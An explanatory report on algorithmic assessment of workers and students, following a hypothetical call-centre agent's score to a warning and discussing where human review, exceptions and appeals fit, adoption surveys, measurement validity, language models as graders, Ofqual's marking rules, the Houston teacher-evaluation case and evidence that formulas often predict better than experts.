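# Human judgement in AI-assisted measurement, decisions and performance assessment

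## How algorithms assess people and where a human can intervene

Algorithmic assessment is the use of software to turn data about a person's work or circumstances into a score, ranking, grade or flag. Employers use it to evaluate call-centre staff and delivery drivers, schools use it to mark essays, and public bodies use it to flag benefit claims for investigation. At work, it is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, in part or in full. A person or another program usually uses the result to decide who gets, for example, a bonus, a university place or a warning.

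Human intervention is any point at which a person can change how an algorithm's output affects someone. It includes a committee choosing the measures and a manager hearing a complaint six months later. A hypothetical case, followed from a phone call to a warning, helps distinguish these points.

### From a phone call to a warning

Ines answers support calls for a broadband company. Each call produces data, meaning recorded facts that nobody has yet interpreted: when the call began and ended, whether she marked the problem as closed, how many stars the customer gave her, and a transcript from speech-recognition software.

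The company wants to know whether Ines solves people's problems and treats them decently. It cannot count either, so it uses proxy measures, which are countable things that stand in for the qualities it wants to know about. A proxy can fail to match the quality it stands for; for example, a closed call is not always a solved problem. The company uses three proxies for Ines: the number of calls she closes in a week, against a target of 200; her average star rating; and the average mark out of 100 that an AI system gives to a sample of twenty of her transcripts.

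Software then puts the three on a common scale. Closing 130 calls out of 200 earns 65 points. For ratings, one star is worth 0 and five stars 100, so an average of 4.2 earns 80. The score is the single number that comes out when the software weights these and adds them up:

score = 0.5 × calls + 0.25 × ratings + 0.25 × transcripts

| Week | Calls closed | Call points | Average rating | Rating points | Transcript mark | Score |
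|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 65 | 4.2 | 80 | 68 | 69.5 |
| 2 | 124 | 62 | 4.2 | 80 | 70 | 68.5 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 4.4 | 85 | 66 | 69.75 |

The company has set the threshold, the cut-off at which a number starts to have consequences, at 70. Three weeks in a row below 70 trigger a recommendation, which is a message to Ines's team leader proposing a written warning. Ines's position changes only with the decision, which here is the team leader's act of putting the warning on her personnel file. If the software filed the warning with nobody in between, that would be a solely automated decision, which in data protection law means a decision without meaningful human involvement. Human involvement is meaningful when it can change the outcome, so a token approval does not count.

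Ines missed the threshold three times, by half a point, a point and a half, and a quarter of a point. A colleague who scores 70.1, just above it, hears nothing. Any threshold treats some people with nearly identical scores differently, so small choices earlier in the process can matter a lot to someone just below it.

### Rules, models and language models as graders

The formula above is a fixed rule. Somebody at the company chose the weights, and anyone with the table and a calculator, including Ines, can check the result.

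A statistical model gets its weights from past cases. The company might take two years of records, mark which customers rang back within a week about the same fault, and have software find the combination of call length, ratings and other measures that best predicts a repeat call. Ines's score would then be an estimate, say a 22 per cent chance that one of her customers rings back. People still choose which outcome to predict, and that is the biggest choice. If they picked "workers who received warnings in the past", the model would reproduce the habits of earlier managers, including their mistakes.

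Both of these are examples of mechanical combination, which means combining information about a person by a fixed rule or formula. A statistical model is also a fixed formula once the company stops adjusting its weights, so the same inputs give the same output. The alternative is holistic judgement, in which somebody combines the information in their head without a fixed rule.

Ines's transcript marks come from a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A company can use one as a grader by giving it a transcript and a rubric (did the agent identify the fault, did she explain the next step, was she polite) and asking for a mark. Nobody has to list in advance which words count as polite, so the model can grade qualities that a simple formula could not, but its marks are also harder to check. A second run on the same transcript can return a different mark.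 Everybody's marks can also shift when the company rewords the rubric or the supplier updates the model, even if staff talk to customers the same way as before. The model can write a justification for each mark, but that is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the mark.

A fixed rule calculates the weekly score, using a language model's output as one input. The decimal places make the score look more precise than its least certain input.

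### Five places where a person can intervene

People first intervene before Ines takes any calls, when they choose the measures, weights, target and threshold. If they had weighted the three measures equally, the same work would have earned her 71.0, 70.7 and 71.7 over the three weeks, and the software would have recommended nothing. Changing these settings affects every worker at once, so a company can use them to fix a fault that affects everybody, such as a target that rewards hurrying customers off the line. But the designers cannot see each worker's circumstances, and cannot know in advance which week Ines's phone will fail.

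Once the score has been calculated, a person can weigh it alongside other evidence. The team leader knows that since the start of the month the company has been sending Ines the customers it is moving to a new billing system, and that those calls run long. The formula doesn't account for this. If the leader treats the 69.5 as one piece of evidence among several and forms her own view, she can make up for the omission. She will do little about an error within the score unless she looks for it. For example, she can't tell whether a transcript mark of 66 is right without reading the transcripts. She may also know a great deal about the people who sit near her and almost nothing about the night shift, so she could treat two workers with the same record quite differently.

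Approving each decision is a narrower job, because the algorithm has already made a recommendation and the leader only answers yes or no. Human review is a person's examination of one case before the algorithm's output takes effect, and an override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Review can stop a bad warning, but because reviewers see only flagged cases, it cannot find a worker who deserved a warning but scored 74 and was not flagged. Reviewers can also err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. A leader who clears forty recommendations on a Friday afternoon with an "approve all" button takes part in the process but hardly reviews the cases.

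A person can also grant an exception when the ordinary rule rests on an assumption that does not hold. In week 2 the phone system went down for three hours of Ines's 37.5-hour week. Someone with the authority to do so could cut her target in proportion, from 200 calls to 184, which would raise the week's score from 68.5 to 71.2 and break the run of three. Companies can write common exceptions into the rule itself (sick leave, training days, the first month in the job) and leave unusual ones to a person. But someone has to notice the problem, and one faulty headset is more likely to go unrecorded than an outage across a whole floor. Exceptions can also be unfair, since a manager who grants them freely may end up applying the rule only to people who never ask for one.

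Leave from work is an obvious test of whether anyone is handling exceptions. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, current and former Meta staff have sued the company, alleging that it used AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted performance rankings to select people for layoffs, and that this disadvantaged people on maternity or disability leave.

In an appeal, a person re-examines a decision after it has taken effect, at the request of whoever it affected. Ines asks for the twenty transcripts behind her week 3 mark and finds two calls in which the line dropped before she could finish. The grader had marked both as if she had hung up on the customer, taking 40 points off each. Restoring those points raises her transcript average from 66 to 70 and her score from 69.75 to 70.75. Hardly anyone else could have caught this, because nobody else from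 the company was on the call. Appeals are valuable because they draw on what the affected person knows, but they come late. The warning has been on Ines's file in the meantime and may already have cost her a bonus. Workers who never learn the grounds for a warning, or who fear being seen as troublemakers, will not appeal. The grader will also keep marking dropped calls wrongly for everybody else until someone reports the problem to the people who chose the measures.

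### How widespread the practice is

How common algorithmic management appears to be depends heavily on what one counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Its working paper on the results, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), defines algorithmic management as software, with or without AI, that takes over some or all of a task that human managers used to do. The accompanying policy brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

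The OECD attributes these high totals to the breadth of its definition. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses software for any one of fifteen purposes, even if the software only collects data about workers without processing it. Four of the purposes concern instructing workers, such as allocating schedules. Seven concern monitoring, including of work speed, location, and the content or tone of calls and emails. The other four concern evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping a leaderboard. A firm whose only tool is a shift planner therefore counts in the 79 per cent, just as Ines's employer would.

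The adoption rate for tools that evaluate workers is about 90 per cent in the United States, as it is for every other category, but only 35 per cent in the European countries (from 27 per cent in Italy to 40 per cent in France) and 11 per cent in Japan. Across all six countries, the rate is 14 per cent for tools that sanction poor performance, the closest on the list to Ines's warning, and 23 per cent for tools that reward good performance.

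The European Commission published a lower headline figure on 14 October 2026, from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion poll, of small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent use AI and algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. The poll counts digital systems that help managers organise staff or support their decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) makes clear that these systems may or may not run on AI. They include tools that only recommend as well as tools that decide.

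The 42 per cent also includes companies that use AI for purposes other than managing staff. The most common use, at 47 per cent, was customer service and client relations, which can mean a chatbot that answers customers and doesn't assess employees. Monitoring of performance and productivity came to 36 per cent. EUbusiness gives this as a share of the enterprises interviewed, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* gives it as a share of those already using the tools. The second reading is almost certainly right, since 47 per cent of all companies can't be using the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. On that reading, roughly 15 per cent of the companies surveyed (36 per cent of 42 per cent) use them to monitor performance and productivity.

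The poll's most reassuring figure, the 90 per cent of companies that say people take the decisions, also needs careful reading because employers are describing themselves. The team leader with the "approve all" button would presumably also answer that people decide. The figure for full automation is self-reported too, and accounts of it differ. EUbusiness reports that 2 per cent of decisions are fully automated, but Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, a Romanian report on the same poll, has 2 per cent of companies using fully automated systems, which seems the more natural result of a question to companies.

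*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, uses a survey of workers to measure whether employees are subject to programs that monitor performance, allocate tasks and schedule work. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of workers use AI themselves. That figure does not show how many workers are assessed by an algorithm.

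### Accuracy, entitlement and law

Should Ines's team leader have to examine the warning before it goes on file? People who disagree about this may be answering different questions.

To test whether human intervention makes decisions more accurate, the company would need a standard of good work that does not depend on the score, perhaps the judgement of experienced colleagues listening to a random sample of calls. It could then use that standard to compare the warnings the formula alone would have produced with those that survived review. The comparison might well show that reviewers made decisions less accurate, if they overrode sound warnings and let unsound ones through. Managers' impressions are a poor substitute for this test. Sixty per cent of the managers in the OECD survey thought that algorithmic tools had improved their decisions, but that measures their confidence, and it concerns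 tools helping managers rather than managers correcting tools.

Even if the comparison showed that review left accuracy unchanged, Ines could still argue that anyone with power over her livelihood ought to listen to her explanation and answer for the result. A sceptic would reply that the company owes her the correct outcome, and that a hearing which never changes anything is a courtesy at best. Data on error rates will not settle that dispute. Managers also worry about who answers for the result. Their most common concern in the OECD survey, at 28 per cent, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27 per cent reported that they could not follow the logic of the algorithm's decisions or recommendations.

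Legal requirements vary from place to place. California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed in 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker and requires human verification when such a system assists in the decision, ITPro reports. If Ines worked there, and if a written warning counts as discipline, her employer would need a person to check the recommendation even if studies showed that such checks made no difference. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, a commentary of November 2026, argues that a system can satisfy EU data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. On that view, Ines might have a right to a human reviewer but no say over the 200 calls.

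## What a performance measure captures and what it leaves out

Ines's score of 69.5 might miss what the company cares about, which would be a problem of validity. A measure is valid for a given use to the extent that evidence supports reading it as the quality it stands for. Her score might also vary for reasons unrelated to her work, which would make it less reliable. A measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, whether on a second run, with a second marker, or on a different sample of the same person's work.

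A reliable measure can have very little validity. The phone system could count Ines's closed calls without error, and the count still wouldn't show whether she is polite. But an unreliable measure can't be very valid. Classical test theory, the standard mathematics of testing, treats every score as a true value plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance (the spread of scores between people) that comes from true differences. A score's correlation with the quality it is meant to measure therefore cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.49, the highest possible correlation is 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

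Measuring means following a procedure that yields a number, while judging means deciding what that number is worth and whether it was the right one to collect. Suppose one of Ines's colleagues closes 60 calls in two days, and 20 of those customers ring back about the same fault. Another closes 48, and 4 ring back. The first agent has closed more calls, but the second has solved more problems, 44 compared with 40. If the phone system counts a repeat call as a new one, the first agent's 20 unsolved problems also give the team 20 more calls to close.

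Problems solved is the better measure, but it is still a proxy. A customer who gives up and changes supplier never rings back, so that problem is counted as solved. The lead of four is also small. If customers rang back at random and independently at these rates, luck would put the first agent ahead about one time in seven. And somebody has to judge how much an angry second call harms the company compared with a longer wait for everyone else in the queue, because no count can settle that.

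### What happens when pay depends on the number

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. Later that decade Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore includes damage to the work itself, which Goodhart's does not, though people often treat the two as the same. Before the broadband company set a target, the agents who closed the most calls may well have been the ones who knew the equipment best. With a target of 200 calls, an agent can reach it by closing calls before testing the line. The count then no longer identifies the best agents, as Goodhart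 would have predicted, and customers are left with dead connections, the kind of damage Campbell described.

Automated essay marking is an early example. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 system that predicted human marks from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Those features can predict quality reasonably well as long as writers don't tailor their essays to the system. For *Stumping e-rater* (2002), Donald Powers and colleagues invited people to fool a later system, e-rater, and one writer got a high mark by repeating the same material dozens of times.

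A measure can do harm even when nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Suppose Ines's employer can count her calls but can't measure the care she takes over each one. She takes some care without any bonus, because she likes doing the job properly. Then the company starts paying per call. Now only speed earns her more money, and the harder she works at it, the more tiring any additional care becomes. So she takes less care, and the company gets more calls of lower quality.

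Holmström and Milgrom derived the bonus rate that would suit the employer best when it can measure only one of two tasks. In simplified notation:

bonus rate = (B₁ − k × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × c)

B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort the company loses for each unit of measured effort it gains. The denominator reduces the bonus further, because a worker paid on a noisy measure bears a risk she dislikes. In it, r is her aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

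Suppose, with invented figures, that a unit of effort on speed is worth £1 and a unit on care £1.50. If each extra unit of speed reduces care by half a unit (k = 0.5), the top line of the formula is £1 − £0.75, so the company should pay a bonus of at most 25p, rather than the £1 it would pay if it ignored the effect on care. If each unit of speed reduces care by two-thirds of a unit, the top line is zero and the company should pay no bonus. An employer can therefore have an excellent measure of one task and still do better with a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom's example was paying teachers by their pupils' test results, which may draw effort away from things the tests don't cover, such as curiosity. The conclusion depends on k, which is negative if speed and care improve together, perhaps because an agent who knows the product is better at both. A bonus for one then improves the other.

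### The case for a manager's opinion, and its price

When a company can't count some of the work that matters, a natural remedy is to let someone who sees that work judge it. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy set out the economic case in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). Ines's team leader knows that Ines trained two new starters in March and that her long calls were the difficult ones. No contract could list all this in advance, and no court could check it afterwards, but the leader can still reward it. A bonus that depends partly on the leader's opinion draws effort back towards work that isn't counted.

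The same feature makes the promise weak. Nobody outside the company can verify good work of this kind, so the company can accept a year of it, call it mediocre and keep the money. Economists call this reneging. It can happen without an outright lie, as when a manager with a tight budget decides that everyone "met expectations". In the model, workers who have lost a promised bonus once stop responding to promises, so the company keeps its word only if their future response is worth more to it than the bonus.

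Suppose the promised bonus is £1,000, and Ines's trust is worth £150 a year to the company beyond what it could get by paying on the formula alone. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, £150 a year for ever is worth £1,500 today, which is more than the bonus, so the company pays. Now suppose it buys a better formula that gets most of the same effort from her without trust. Trust then adds only £60 a year, worth £600 today, so the company gains by breaking its promise. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy showed that the two kinds of measure can support each other, but that a good enough objective measure can make every promise based on subjective assessment impossible to keep, including promises that would have worked better than the formula.

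### How much of a rating is about the worker

A manager who keeps her promises can still misjudge a worker, and research on supervisors' ratings suggests that two honest managers will often disagree. Chockalingam Viswesvaran, Deniz Ones and Frank Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, pooled earlier studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker's overall performance. The average correlation between two peers' ratings was 0.42.

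If we treat disagreement between supervisors as error, the figure of 0.52 means that about half the spread in one supervisor's ratings reflects something a second supervisor would also see, not that supervisors are right 52 per cent of the time. A single rating could then correlate at most 0.72 (the square root of 0.52) with true performance. Averaging ratings from more supervisors improves reliability. The standard formula gives 0.68 for two supervisors and 0.81 for four, though few workers have four supervisors who know their work.

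Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, examined how much ratings reflect the person rated and how much they reflect the rater. They used two sets of ratings, covering about 4,500 managers in all. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates had rated each manager, and the managers had also rated themselves, so the researchers could separate what the raters agreed on from what was peculiar to each. Raters' individual tendencies, such as general leniency or letting one good impression colour everything else, accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in one set and 53 per cent in the other. The managers' actual performance accounted for 21 and 25 per cent. Most of the remainder was random error.

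So ratings in these data reflected the rater more than the person rated. The rater's influence need not all be prejudice. Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon argued in 2000 that raters see different parts of a job, so some of their disagreement is information about the work. The ratings in Scullen's data were also collected for managers' development, and bosses might rate differently, though not obviously more accurately, when pay is at stake. Inconsistency among raters is one reason fixed formulas often predict better than people. It also means that adding a manager's opinion to Ines's score would cover some of what the formula misses but make the score depend partly on that manager's rating habits.

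### Language models as graders

A language model can read material that a formula cannot, and it doesn't get tired as a person does, so it might combine the strengths of both. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's marks with people's, and the results depend a good deal on which statistic they use.

*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement by the e-Assessment Association, the professional body for digital assessment, reports that one project reached more than 91 per cent agreement with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. This could be impressive or fairly ordinary, depending on the spread of marks, which the statement does not give. If an exam had only a pass and a fail, and the model and the examiner each passed 90 per cent of answers at random, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects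 for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible, so 91 per cent becomes (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. With ten equally common marks, the same 91 per cent would give a kappa of 0.9.

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) comes closest to what Ines's employer does with transcripts. Experts and a language model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management, and two experts rated about a quarter of the conversations so that the researchers could compare their ratings. Even after several rounds of training to a common standard, the experts agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas from 0.45 to 0.64. The model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a fair argument for using the model instead of a single expert, but it doesn't show that either measures conflict resolution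 well.

Agreement between human markers can be even lower. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts marked answers to management problems on a scale of 1 to 5, and the correlation across all 120 pairs of experts was just 0.158. A language model's marks were mostly within one point of the experts' average, which is a much steadier target than any one expert's marks because individual quirks partly cancel out. But on one of the qualities marked, the model ranked the answers much as the experts did (a rank correlation of 0.70) while giving them an average of 3.50, compared with the experts' 4.59. A company that only wants a ranking could tolerate this gap. It would be a serious problem for a company with a fixed threshold like Ines's, because a threshold of 4, for example, is above the model's average and below the experts'.

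*Review Arcade* (2026) found the same split in model-written reviews of scientific papers. One model's ratings, from Qwen3.6-35B, correlated at 0.281 with human reviewers' ratings, slightly above the 0.264 between humans, yet the models' marks were further from the human ones on average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) concludes more generally that overall agreement with people alone can't establish a grader's quality, because models also differ in how severe they are, how much of the scale they use and which criteria they respond to.

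Agreement is higher when the question is narrower. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) had the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade the comments that programmers write on each other's code. Two of the researchers then checked a random 100, settling their differences by discussion. Kappa was 0.85 for whether a comment was relevant and 0.64 for whether it was clear. The sample is small, and the two researchers had designed the grading scheme. The pattern is still plausible, because people can probably agree more easily on whether a comment addresses the code than on whether it is clear.

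Studies differ on how closely machine marks for student essays agree with human marks. Li and colleagues, who reviewed the research on essay scoring, call the findings mixed and agreement "highly context-dependent". *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes such agreement as specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A successful trial at one university is therefore weak evidence that machine and human marks would agree at another.

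*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared three models with human assessors on academic English written by graduate students who spoke it as a second language. The human assessors nearly always agreed with each other more than with a model, but agreement was highest among the models. A school that checks one model's mark with a second model should therefore not treat the two marks as independent, because the second model may well make the same mistakes.

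Length and style are the best-known distortions. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji reported in *Style Over Substance* (2023) that answers with factual errors fared better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That result came from 2023 models, and a newer study found a model less swayed by length than people were. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) examined essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of student writing with a single overall mark for each piece. The human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, while the model's marks followed length much less closely. The paper suggests that the model kept to the rubric and the people confused length with quality. That may be right, but a longer essay can also be better because it has room for a second argument and some evidence, and a grader that discounts length would then miss part of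 the essay's quality.

The larger distortion in that study was that models trained to follow instructions tended to mark more harshly than people did, enough to substantially undervalue students if the marks weren't corrected. In principle the correction is easy, since a school could add four marks if the model were always four marks too harsh. But the school would have to estimate the gap on its own students' work, and estimate it again whenever the model or the prompt changed.

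### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. It told awarding organisations (exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) this in September 2023. Its policy paper the following April explained that its rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency in AI marks could make results unfair (Ofqual, 2024). The regulator had some reason for caution, since in 2020 the government had abandoned grades calculated by algorithm for A levels, the main school-leaving exams.

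The first reason is Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* gives as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Even a model that marked perfectly would not be a person, so it could comply only if Ofqual changed its rules. The definition also covers reviews, so a student who challenges a mark needs a human reviewer too. Some kinds of computer marking are still allowed. The 2024 paper does not count a system as AI if experts set the marking scheme and the software cannot depart from it.

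*Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual (Williamson, 2026), states the ban more broadly, as covering AI as a "sole or primary marker". Ofqual's approach "remains the same" after a July 2026 update, according to *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children. Ofqual does encourage work on AI that checks human marking, and sees promise in using AI to train new markers.

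Williamson's paper also explains why matching human marks would not satisfy the regulator. A system could reproduce examiners' marks by copying their mistakes, or by relying on features unrelated to what the exam tests. Experts can trace how each feature contributed to a mark from an older scoring engine, but not to one from a language model. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the paper, points out that explanations of an AI mark may be unreliable, unavailable or hard to interpret, which makes the mark harder for students to challenge when they ask for a review.

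The e-Assessment Association replies that human examiners also tire and drift, and that regulators should ask whether AI makes the whole process more accurate and fairer. That is a reasonable test, and Williamson accepts principled arguments for automated marking under the right conditions, with evidence specific to each qualification. The association's 91 per cent project sent answers to a person when the system's confidence was low, but Williamson warns that the confidence measures of current AI systems do not necessarily reflect their accuracy. If the system marked an answer wrongly with high confidence, the person would never see it.

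Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework. The guidance drew press attention in November 2026. According to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*, the council says AI must never be the sole or primary marker. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school, objected that teachers have had no training for this and that nobody has shown general chatbots can mark fairly. It may be hard to tell a teacher who marked an essay from one who read the chatbot's mark, skimmed the essay and agreed. Williamson lists the amount of human involvement needed as an open question.

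### The Houston teachers

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model assumes that the worker and the employer can both verify the objective measure. Neither could in Houston, Texas, where, Education Week (2017) reports, value-added scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16. A value-added score compares pupils' test results with those a statistical model predicted from their earlier results, and attributes the difference to the teacher. If the model predicts a class average of 70 and the class averages 66, the teacher looks ineffective, whatever else happened that year. Education Week adds that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of English-language learners at risk of lower scores.

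Courthouse News reports that the school district announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Ravitch (2017), a historian of education who opposes the method, writes in the blog post *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that 221 teachers were dismissed over their scores in one year. SAS Institute, which produced the scores, treated its algorithm as a trade secret and would not disclose it to the teachers or the district, so a teacher who suspected a mistake had no way to check for one.

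The teachers' union and a group of teachers sued in 2014. In his opinion of 4 May 2017 in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith found nothing "inherently objectionable" in an employer's wish to quantify performance. He saw the problem as a conflict between commercial secrecy and the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars a public body from taking away someone's property, including a protected job, without due process. A teacher facing dismissal has a right to hear the grounds in enough detail to show any errors in them. The AI Incident Database quotes him as saying that a score might be wrong for reasons ranging from data-entry mistakes to computer glitches.

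In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge refused to dismiss the claim about unfair procedure, so it could go to trial. He ruled for the district on the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use at all, because a policy challenged on that ground needs only some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and a crude measure can meet that test. Midpage's summary of the case lists among the precedents a Tennessee decision that upheld a similar system as a blunt but permissible tool. The judge did not find that any teacher's score was wrong, ban value-added measures, or order SAS to reveal its code.

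No trial followed, so no court finally decided whether Houston had violated the teachers' rights. The district settled in October 2017 and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The central term, according to the union's announcement, which Ravitch (2017) republished, was that the district would not use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score. The union expected this to end such dismissals in practice because, according to a press release from AFT, its national parent, the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard. But the promise itself did not bar Houston from dismissing teachers over value-added scores they could check.

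## The case against intervention: fixed rules often predict better

Unlike the Houston teachers, Ines can check her score, so suppose she has done so and it is correct. Her team leader can now follow the formula or look at the record and decide for herself. The argument for following the formula goes like this:

1. The aim of the decision is accurate prediction, for example of who will do the job well.
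2. Given the same information, mechanical combination predicts at least as well as holistic judgement.
3. People who may override a formula do so too often, so their bad overrides cost more than their good ones gain.
4. Letting people override the formula therefore makes decisions less accurate.

Decades of research support the claim that formulas predict at least as well as people. But this doesn't show that overriding a formula is harmful. A team leader who predicts worse than the formula overall could still improve on it by overriding it only when she knows something it leaves out. The case against intervention therefore also needs evidence about overrides, and there is much less of that.

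### The same information, combined in two ways

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate with a book that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules and concluded that the rules generally did at least as well. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish the two methods by how the data are combined, whatever the data are. A formula that includes an interviewer's rating is still mechanical, and a committee that studies test scores before voting is still using holistic judgement.

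Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinical prediction. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Because the formula had no substantial advantage in more than half of them, the premise is only that formulas predict "at least as well" as experts. That is enough for the argument, because a formula that predicts as well as an expert is usually cheaper.

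The closest evidence for employers and schools comes from Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. They gathered 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and an expert had predicted the same outcome from information that was as similar as possible. The formula never had information that the expert lacked, and the expert often had more. These are the average correlations between prediction and outcome:

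| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, though the difference was sometimes tiny. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

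These numbers may somewhat overstate the formula's advantage, because a formula whose weights were chosen to fit a sample predicts better on that sample than it would on new people. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this. Under their strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but never reversed. Formulas with equal weights avoid the problem because their weights aren't fitted to any sample. Five of the nine job-performance samples used equal weights, and there the formula's lead was between 0.07 and 0.12, smaller than the overall gap of 0.16 but always in the same direction.

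So a simple formula can beat an expert, but it needs sensible inputs. All these formulas combined measures such as ability tests, structured exercises and interview ratings, and the research doesn't support a formula built on a bad proxy.

### What the gap means for a hundred people

A correlation of 0.44 is hard to picture. Suppose predicted and actual performance are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud. Now pick people at random from the half with the best predictions. The share of them who turn out to be better than the median worker is:

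share above the median = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the correlation, and arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. The formula comes from plotting each person as a point, with predicted performance on the horizontal axis and the part of actual performance that the prediction missed on the vertical axis, both in standard units. The cloud of points is round, so the share of people in any slice depends only on the slice's angle.

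The half of people with the highest predicted performance fill the right-hand half of the circle. A line through the centre separates those who will do better than the median from those who will do worse. If the prediction is useless, this line is horizontal and cuts the right-hand half into two 90-degree slices. A useful prediction tilts the line by arcsin(r), which widens the slice of good performers by the same angle.

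A correlation of 0.44 corresponds to a tilt of about 26 degrees, and (90 + 26)/180 gives roughly 65 in 100. A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to a tilt of about 16 degrees, which gives 59 in 100. Picking at random would give 50 in 100.

So switching from holistic judgement to a formula would replace about six below-median performers in every hundred people with above-median ones. Kuncel and colleagues describe the same gap as a improvement of more than 50 per cent in prediction, because 0.44 is more than one and a half times 0.28. For a company that hires thousands of people a year, six in a hundred is a lot of people. But for someone deciding about Ines, it also matters that the formula would still be wrong about 35 of the 100.

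### Why experts lose to formulas

Experts can know a great deal and still predict less accurately than a fixed rule, because they don't apply their knowledge the same way each time. Kuncel and colleagues explain this with the lens model, a framework from the 1950s that compares how much weight a judge gives each piece of evidence with how well that evidence predicts the outcome. Judges tend to change their weights from case to case. A manager might give past achievements a lot of weight for one candidate and hardly consider them for the next.

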